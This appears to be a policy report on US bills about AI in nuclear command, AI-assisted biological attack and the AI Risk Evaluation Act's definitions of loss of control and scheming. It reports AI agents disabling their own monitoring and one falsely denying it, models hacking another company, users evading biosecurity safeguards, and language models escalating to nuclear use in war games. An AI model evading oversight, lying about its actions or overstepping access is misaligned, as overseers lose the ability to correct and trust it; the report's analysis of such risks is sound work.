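People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because some of the advice was right.

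*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, looked directly at wrong advice. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

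The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested than to whether it was an AI. The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they did not test this. The two groups also took the test three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

These results are somewhat reassuring about officers, but less so about the president, who makes the launch decision and may have no military training. Identifying an aircraft in a picture in seven seconds is also very different from deciding whether a country is under attack, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate the chance that a leader would accept a false warning. They do show that human review reduces a machine's errors without eliminating them, and that the reviewer's preparation matters.

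More accurate AI might not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a system that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People might therefore find it harder to question a mistake by a warning system that is almost always right.

People can also wrongly reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. Brown similarly worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. Requiring a human decision does not protect against this kind of mistake.

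### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have simulated crises to study what advice an AI might give. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

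On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. The program randomly replaced some chosen actions with more violent ones to represent accidents and unauthorized acts.

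At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces in the battle area, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A side reached full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

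GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, largely because it held back. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne concludes that testers cannot assume a model that is cautious in one setting will be cautious in another. This matters for nuclear advice because a president facing incoming missiles would have a deadline.

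The experiment is a poor forecast of what a government would do, or even of what these models would advise. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other details. A larger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In some scenarios, players were also told that their opportunity might never come again.

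Payne also did not have people play the same game, so his results do not show whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. This study is better evidence than Payne's that models and people behave differently, although newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

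Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His findings matter more for AI that gives advice, which the 2023 Act does not restrict. They suggest that the realistic tests in Gillibrand's bill should include time pressure and a losing position.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Many specialists think the launch ban is correct but badly incomplete. An article in War on the Rocks argues that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes control of nuclear weapons, does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly argues that autonomous weapons and AI decision support create new routes to nuclear escalation that the main international efforts do not adequately address.

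There is also disagreement about what a "human in the loop" must do. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had promised human control over nuclear decisions without agreeing on what that meant in practice. They also feared that officers who relied on machines would gradually lose the skills needed to overrule them. If that happened, a person would still approve every launch, as the law required, but that approval would become a weaker safeguard over time. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

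The critics propose several such safeguards. The 2025 workshop proposed that the government compare AI with other ways of giving a president more time, including changes in doctrine. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report lists a way to report incidents and a special testing program for AI in nuclear systems that covers how people and software perform together. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and for nuclear powers to move away from plans that require prompt retaliation.

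That last proposal would probably do the most good. A president who does not have to answer a warning within minutes can wait to see whether it is real. That helps whether a false alarm comes from a 46-cent chip, sunlight on clouds or an AI model, so the proposal would address most of the pathways, including ones nobody has thought of. But it is much harder to enact than a launch ban, because the United States would have to change how it plans to fight a nuclear war.

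### The case for the ban

Defenders can accept nearly all of this criticism and still support the ban. The military would give up almost nothing, since commanders say they do not want what the ban forbids, and the ban would bind later presidents. It would also set officials a clear limit on automation. The 2026 report warns of function creep, in which AI installed for a harmless purpose gradually takes on more sensitive ones. Without a legal limit, each step toward automation might look like a small extension of the last.

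The diplomatic argument for a statute is that it could reassure rivals, as the National Security Commission hoped a public pledge would. Workshop participants feared that governments would assume an adversary had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch. That belief could be dangerous in a crisis even if it were wrong. A statute would be better evidence of US restraint than a policy statement, because Congress would have to repeal it in public. But it would not solve the problem of verification, which the Federation of American Scientists also raises.

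Guerra argues in *Modernizing Arms Control* for writing the human-in-the-loop rule into law, partly because talks with China have stalled. After the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, Beijing insisted on preconditions for further progress, including American concessions on Taiwan. Congress could pass a statute without waiting for Beijing. It is uncertain whether China would respond. Russia is the one major nuclear power missing from the human-control statements, and it has even less obvious reason to respond.

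A more serious objection is that members of Congress might pass the ban, feel they had dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, and leave the more likely dangers unaddressed. The record gives that fear only limited support. Gillibrand and the Senate committee both paired their bans with wider rules on military AI, but Congress has so far enacted only the declaration in section 1638.

The table compares the pathways with four of the texts. "Not covered" means the text neither forbids the danger nor sets rules to reduce it. Section 1638 sets a policy without penalties.

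| Pathway | 2023 Act | Section 1638 (law) | Gillibrand bill | 2026 Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches by itself | Barred if the system counts as an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control | AI "should not" erode human action in carrying out the president's decision | Barred | Barred, unless a president's advance order counts as the decision |
| A false or misread warning | Not covered | Encourages AI in early warning | Allowed after testing and senior approval | Not covered |
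| Advice that narrows a leader's options or time | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed, with rules on explanation and override "as appropriate" | Covered only on a broad reading |
| AI chooses nuclear targets | Barred only if an autonomous weapon does so without meaningful human control | Not covered | Barred | Not covered |
| AI tracking makes a rival fear a first strike | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
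| Faked information | Not covered | Covers the checks on launch orders, but not false evidence of an attack | Testing may reveal weaknesses | Not covered |
| An attack on NC3 software | Not covered | Urges care that AI does not make systems easier to compromise | Testing and fallback procedures for AI systems | Not covered |

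## Bills that order a study of AI-assisted biological attack

On July 18, 2023, while Markey was seeking votes for the launch ban, he and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, announced two bills on AI and biological weapons. The bills address a scenario in which a person with no laboratory training asks an AI system how to start an epidemic and gets instructions good enough to follow. They would have ordered the health department to assess the danger and plan for it, without prohibiting anything.

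### The classroom exercise and the Senate hearing

The most vivid version of this scenario had come from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a few weeks earlier. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour testing whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how someone might obtain them, and seldom refused to answer. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents accessible even to people "with little or no laboratory training".

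The researchers acknowledged that this was a classroom exercise with no pre-registration or detailed records, and that the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk. No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the researchers conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

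A press release from Senator Markey's office (2023) justified the bills by citing "increasing warnings" that AI might let malicious people design weapons "with limited technical knowledge". That is close to the MIT scenario, but the release mentions neither the exercise nor any other study. Others had raised the same worry, including Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, who testified to the Senate in March. Budd said the government must not be "caught flat-footed", and Markey argued that it had responded too slowly to earlier technologies. Both arguments support preparing even though nobody yet knows how large the danger is.

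Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified at a Senate hearing on July 25, a week after the sponsors announced their bills. He said his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or on Google. According to Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, the models available then could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Reuters, 2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm.

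Amodei only outlined the results, so the senators could not judge them. But his forecast covered a specific period, July 2025 to July 2026, so others could check it. He also asked for more than Markey and Budd had proposed. He wanted Congress to require developers to test their models and release only those that passed.

### What the bills order, and from whom

The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have added one subsection to the Public Health Service Act. The subsection would have required the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the health department official who plans for emergencies, to conduct risk assessments and carry out initiatives "to address whether" advances in AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas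 Republican, sponsored the House version, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

Unlike the launch ban, this bill uses the word "whether," which leaves open the possibility that the danger is not real. It also does not mention untrained users, so the assistant secretary could study trained biologists too. The bill sets no deadline, and the office "may" carry out the two activities it describes, monitoring catastrophic biological risks and summarizing the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, but does not have to, so an official could comply with very little work.

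The second bill, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), assumes that the danger exists and would require a plan. Budd and Markey reintroduced it in February 2025. The health secretary would have 180 days to send Congress a strategy that sets out the department's duties, measures of success and gaps in public health capabilities. The strategy would have to cover at least AI-assisted biological weapons and viruses and bacteria designed to resist treatment.

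A third text, section 407 of a bill to renew the main federal law on pandemic preparedness, came closest to commissioning independent research. AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")* (2023) reproduces it. The secretary would have sought a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI might threaten health security. Congress never passed the renewal, and the existing law's authorization lapsed at the end of 2023, according to GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research. In 2026, Representatives Neal Dunn of Florida and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts took over the effort to renew the law, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* by ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

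| Bill | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment Act, 2023 | Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response | Risk assessments and initiatives | None | Lapsed with that Congress |
| Strategy bill, 2023 and 2025 | Health secretary | A strategy for Congress | 180 days in the 2025 text | First version lapsed; second still in committee |
| Section 407, 2023 | National Academies, then the health secretary | A study, then an account of the response | Contract sought within 45 days; study two years after the contract; account one year after the study | Lapsed with that Congress |
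| Engineering Biology Readiness Act, 2026 | Authors of the federal biodefense threat assessment | A section on the risks of engineering biology, and advice on updating the law | The assessment's next update, due every two years | Not law |

A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology in December 2025. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) spoke for the Johns Hopkins center that had endorsed the Risk Assessment Act two years earlier. By September 2026, OpenAI was supporting three newer bills, which it said would help keep AI from worsening the threat of biological weapons, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). One of them is the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. A Senate bill that seems to have the same purpose would prepare biological data for use in AI models, according to the Congressional Research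 Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Preparing that data would advance the use of AI in biology at least as much as it would protect people from the risks.

### A claim that researchers can test

Unlike the nuclear scenario, the biological one rests on the measurable claim that AI gives people uplift, meaning that they do better at a dangerous task with an AI system than with ordinary tools. To test this claim, a researcher can randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI system or only the internet, then give both groups a task that stands in for the dangerous one. If the two groups do equally well, the AI system makes novices no more dangerous than they would be with the internet alone.

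Such a trial tests only one part of what an attack requires. An attacker also needs intent, materials and enough undisturbed time, which no experiment can include. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people with strong forecasting records, and subject experts, what a large uplift would mean for the world. They associated a fivefold uplift in a repeated trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, a serious increase but much smaller than the one in the laboratory.

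### How the evidence moved from 2024 to 2026

The first controlled studies mostly did not support the scenario. RAND and OpenAI each ran one in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people who used AI. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups both with studies that tested planning and information retrieval on paper. An attacker also has to succeed in the laboratory, where much of the necessary skill comes from practice.

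AI models improved quickly in 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, while saying that it had no definitive evidence of such help. Amodei had described early signs of risk in 2023, but the developers acted in 2025 because they could not show that the risk was absent. Public laboratory trials were still too small or too short to settle whether the risk was real, and some had no more than ten participants.

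Hong and colleagues ran the largest one that summer. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus, and the only training they received was in safety. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They registered their plan beforehand, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

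Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. With so few finishers, the result is consistent with AI being useless or with it more than doubling the chance of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest gain was on a task that 69 percent of the group completed, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

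Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

Computer-based tests reported in the same month, February 2026, gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI often raised novices to expert level on such tasks, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, both the MIT exercise and the big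 laboratory trial tested people who gain less from AI. The Risk Assessment Act does not mention novices, so it would have allowed a study of people with basic training.

In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reexamined the chat logs of the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. The reassuring result was therefore partly due to errors that developers were already correcting. A week earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that policymakers rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

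Developers also continued to publish reassuring results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan an attack more than the existing Kimi K3 did. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The trial tested only written plans, had few participants and one extreme outlier, and was mainly meant to measure the extra risk of releasing Beam, so it provides little evidence about the risk from AI in general.

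Amodei's forecast is therefore still in doubt, even though the period it covered has ended. In the summer of 2025, AI did not noticeably help novices finish the work. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with 2026 models, which his forecast was mainly about.

### Whether a study ages better than a ban

After the MIT exercise, Soice and colleagues proposed that outside specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. If Congress had made that proposal law, the cut-off would have missed later models that are much smaller than GPT-3 and much more capable. The null results of 2024 would also have given opponents a good argument for repeal. The Risk Assessment Act would have had neither problem, because an order to study whether a risk exists still makes sense when the evidence changes.

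The launch ban is justified for a different reason, mainly one of principle that no error rate would change, and it would place almost no burden on the military. Congress has no act in biology that it could ban with so little burden, since developing a biological weapon is already a federal crime. A new prohibition would have to fall on AI developers or on companies that sell custom-made DNA, and they would lose money and useful products. Whether those losses are justified depends on how much AI would help an attacker, so a study is a sensible first step.

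But a study can be out of date by the time it arrives. If Congress had enacted section 407 at the end of 2023, the health secretary would have sought a contract by about mid-February 2024. The National Academies' report would have been due two years after the contract, in early 2026, and the department's report on its response a year after that. Hong and colleagues published their trial on February 18, 2026, probably too late for the Academies to use. The department would then have spent 2026 responding to a report based largely on the weaker models of 2024 and 2025. The Risk Assessment Act creates a standing duty, which suits a fast-moving subject better, but it sets no deadline, so no one would have to submit anything. A yearly report, like the one Congress requires on autonomous weapons through 2029, would have provided both a continuing duty and a deadline.

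The research went ahead without any of these bills. Active Site (the organization behind the laboratory trial) and the AI companies did much of what the sponsors wanted the government to do, although the companies were assessing their own products. But no official had a duty to collect the results and respond to them.

A study does very little if the danger is already present. None of the three 2023 texts would make a company test a model, withhold it or let health officials examine it before release, and the two Markey-Budd bills provide no money for the work they order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users had already evaded its biological protections, though these users were working scientists and the company did not allege that they meant harm. A study could also give Congress the same false comfort as the launch ban, and waiting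 for firm proof is risky because that proof might be an outbreak.

An attacker who wants to build a virus has to get the genetic material from somewhere, whether he learned how from a chatbot or a textbook, so sellers can help protect against both by checking orders and customers. On November 5, 2026, the White House adopted a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that make these checks. The policy does not bind other buyers, and a later administration could withdraw it. Earlier in the year, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms had asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone, but by mid-November Congress had not done so.

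## How the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines loss of control

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938. Unlike the biology bills, which would only have had officials study AI, it would require AI companies to take part in government tests. The Energy Department would measure how likely the largest AI systems are to cause several kinds of incident, beginning with a "loss-of-control scenario". Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The bill defines it so broadly that a chatbot would qualify by using bullet points after its operator told it not to.

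### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers companies based on how much computation they use to train their AI systems, regardless of what those systems can do. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation they will use, and no official has to judge how capable the resulting system will be. But such thresholds become outdated, as one set at the size of GPT-3 would have, because developers keep getting better models out of the same amount of computation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold.

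The energy secretary could propose a new definition, a power that Biometric Update treats as a way to keep the threshold up to date. But the new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is as hard as passing a new statute.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce. A small firm that substantially modified a very large open model would therefore have the same duties and face the same fines as the company that built it.

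Covered developers must participate in the Energy Department's program and give the secretary, on request, the information the program needs. That may include the code, the training data, the model's design and its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy). Nobody may deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with these duties. Deploying means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing a model for free but not using it inside the company.

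Anyone who breaks the duties or the ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day". A violation lasting a year would therefore bring a fine of at least $365 million, with no upper limit. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or by what procedure.

### From the tests to a plan for Congress

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. The program would offer standardized and classified tests, and its red teams (testers who act as attackers) would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, it would also arrange assessments by independent outsiders. The bill provides no new money for the program (Chemical Facility Security News, *Review*, 2025).

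The tests would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term with six parts:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will weaponize the system
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behavior
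- an attempt at any of these

The drafting is imprecise in places. The fourth item joins civil liberties, competition and labor markets with "and", so a strict reader could argue that all three must be harmed. The weaponization item covers enemies of the United States, so an untrained person who starts an epidemic with a chatbot's help would count only if "another adversary" is read broadly enough to include that person.

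The Act defines scheming as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding what a system can do or by trying to get around oversight or shutdown. This overlaps with the definition of loss of control, which also includes subverting oversight. But scheming requires deception, which is much harder for a tester to establish than a failed safeguard.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor computing hardware and cloud services automatically. That leaves about nine months after the deadline for setting up the program to test the systems and write the plan. The secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress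 renewed it, and the duty to participate would then have no effect.

The department would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence", and would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A system counts as superintelligent if it can work by itself for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", or if someone could easily modify it to do all three.

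"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond the ablest people, but AI that matched people at most tasks would meet the bill's second condition. The third condition is hedged so heavily that testers would struggle to rule it out for any system that writes good code. However, no company's duties depend on this definition. The energy secretary could describe nationalization as an option but could not carry it out.

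### Testing without a pass mark

Several press accounts describe a stronger bill. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, no model could go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and fines would accumulate for every day a product ran "without government clearance". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, refers to "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update refers to "pre-market approvals".

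The bill bars deployment unless the developer is meeting its duties to participate in testing and hand over information. It does not require government approval or a minimum test score. The developer receives a formal report on the risks that testers found, but the department's containment measures are only recommendations. A developer that meets its duties could therefore release a model immediately after receiving the report, even if the model had failed every test.

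Nextgov seems to have mistaken the things the secretary may request, such as training data and weights, for standards that a model must meet. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* is more accurate, but it says the developer must show that its product complies, while the bill requires the developer to comply. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the first report, was the most accurate. It explained that developers could not deploy "until complying with its requirements".

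The bill is easy to mistake for a licensing law because it includes a government test, a ban on release and a heavy fine, as licensing laws normally do. The plan due in 360 days would also have to recommend licensing requirements, but Congress would need to pass another law to adopt them.

Critics are also partly right that the bill would let the government hold up a model. Reason quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The bill does not define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. An official could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is over, or could keep asking for more documents. Either would delay a release without a formal refusal. A deadline after which the developer could go ahead would remove most of this problem.

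### Three cases

The Act defines a loss-of-control scenario by listing seven kinds of conduct, labeled (A) to (G), and any one of them meets the definition. The three cases below differ greatly in seriousness.

In the mildest case, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot tells it to write in plain paragraphs, but the chatbot answers a customer with a bulleted list. This meets part (A) of the definition, because the chatbot behaved contrary to an instruction, and part (B), because it deviated from an operator's rule. Nobody is worse off, and the customer may prefer the list. If the customer had made the rule, it would be less clear that part (B) applies, because the bill does not define "operator".

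In the second case, a programmer asks an AI coding agent to fix a fault and leave one file alone. The agent edits the file anyway. Parts (A) and (B) apply again. Part (D) also applies, because the agent operated beyond the scope its operator intended. How much this matters depends on what was in the file, whether the agent overlooked the instruction or overrode it, and whether the programmer can undo the change. The definition includes none of these factors, so correcting a spelling mistake counts the same as deleting a customer database.

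The third case is real and comes from two incidents that OpenAI described in October 2026. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehavior. Both agents were doing routine work and took ordinary instructions as permission. One of them then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

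| Part | Conduct | Chatbot ignores a formatting rule | Coding agent edits a protected file | Agents weaken monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| (B) | Deviates from its designers' or operators' rules | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| (C) | Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization | No | Only if the file contains them | Yes, unless the agents' instructions count as authorization |
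| (D) | Operates beyond the intended scope | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| (E) | Pursues goals other than those intended | No | Unlikely | Unknown |
| (F) | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | No | Only if the file controls them | Yes, unless "subverts" implies a purpose |
| (G) | Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | No | No | No |

All three cases meet the definition. It is least clear whether the most serious one meets (C) and (F), the parts written for such cases, because they may depend on how the agents understood their instructions or what they were trying to do. Whether that case also involved scheming depends on whether the false denial was deceptive or mistaken, and OpenAI could not explain its agents' behavior.

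### Why the definition catches trivial faults

Parts (A), (B) and (D) all describe a system not doing what people wanted, which is true of every software fault. None of the three requires the behavior to be harmful, lasting, or hard to correct, though difficulty of correction is what distinguishes a loss of control from an ordinary fault.

Part (A) also produces an odd result when an operator's instructions conflict with the designers' rules. Suppose an operator orders a model to help make a poison, and the model refuses because its designers trained it to. The model has behaved contrary to an operator's instruction, but if it had obeyed, it would have deviated from the designers' rules. Either outcome would count as a loss-of-control scenario under the bill, even though the refusal is a safeguard that worked.

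A lawyer could read the definition more narrowly. Part (G) begins with "otherwise", which may imply that the earlier parts are also examples of behavior harmful to humanity. Courts also sometimes use a term's ordinary meaning to narrow its statutory definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat the irritant chemicals a woman had put on a rival's doorknob as a "chemical weapon", although the definition could be read to include them. But judges would probably never interpret the definition in S. 2938, because none of the bill's penalties depends on whether an incident has happened. Energy Department testers would apply it when deciding what to count.

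A count that weighs all incidents equally could mislead Congress. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks, and testers record 500 broken formatting rules, 40 edits to protected files and 2 disabled monitors, for a total of 542 incidents. The developer's next model follows small instructions better, so it breaks 200 formatting rules and makes 30 edits to protected files, but it disables 10 monitors. The total has fallen by more than half, to 240, while the most dangerous conduct, disabling monitors, has become five times as common. A developer could also improve its score most by training its models to follow formatting rules.

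Defenders of the bill can answer that a wide definition does little harm in a research program, where missing a new kind of failure would be worse than recording too many. The testers could also sort their results by type, and the plan for Congress must discuss scheming, self-replication and a few other behaviors by name. This is a fair defense of the bill as a study, but it is weaker once the plan recommends licensing based on the data or someone copies the definition into a law with penalties.

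A narrower definition could read as follows:

> A "loss-of-control scenario" is any situation where an AI system, without specific authorization from a person entitled to give it, (A) disables, alters or evades a technical safeguard that people use to monitor, restrict, correct or stop an AI system; (B) gains access to systems or computing resources, or copies itself, beyond what its task permits; (C) continues an action after an authorized person has ordered it to stop, in a way that risks serious harm; or (D) otherwise acts against its operators' intentions in a way that risks serious harm and that they cannot readily correct. A general instruction to complete a task is not specific authorization.

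The chatbot's bulleted list would no longer count. The forbidden edit would count only if the programmer had locked the file and the agent had unlocked it, or if the file was part of a safeguard. The OpenAI incidents would count without proof of what the agents were trying to do, because the definition's last sentence settles whether routine instructions amounted to permission. Part (B) is meant for cases like the intrusion earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own. In the present text, that intrusion fits most naturally under the vague part (D).

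This version also has drawbacks. Testers could disagree about what "serious harm" and "readily" mean, and seemingly trivial violations of instructions may be early signs of something worse. The program could record these violations separately, as instruction failures, and leave them out of the main count.

### Supporters and critics

The sponsors' statements hardly mention loss of control. In Hawley's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the senators raise concerns about national security, infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs, but the memo they gave to Axios lists loss of control and weaponization as examples of what the program would examine. Covering jobs as well as loss of control let people who doubt that AI will ever escape control support the bill for the sake of jobs, but it also put labor markets into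 a testing program that has no obvious way to measure them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone alive, published a detailed defense of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal views. The article welcomes the bill because the government would learn what the most advanced systems can do before the public gets them. It also takes the nationalization clause as a sign that the sponsors are serious about superintelligence, while *Reason* called the clause ominous.

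The MIRI author sees two main gaps in the bill. It does not require the plan to address superintelligence built abroad, and it does not require developers to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally. The bill may do slightly better on training than the author suggests, because anyone taking steps to start a training run already counts as a covered developer and would have to answer the secretary's requests. But a system is "advanced" only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could reply that no such system exists yet.

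The bill's gap on internal use is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring inside the company, where the ban on deployment would not apply. The MIRI author described the bill's faults as a handful of small issues, but this one looks larger after October 2026.

Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, said that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about oversight (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Congress could accept this argument without estimating the risk itself, but skeptics can dismiss the industry's forecasts as marketing. A better argument for the bill may be that its tests would replace some of the guesswork on both sides with data.

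In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations asked for much more than the group had a year earlier, calling for mandatory safety standards, set and enforced by the government, and compulsory independent audits. S. 2938 contains no such standards and requires outside assessments only "to the extent feasible".

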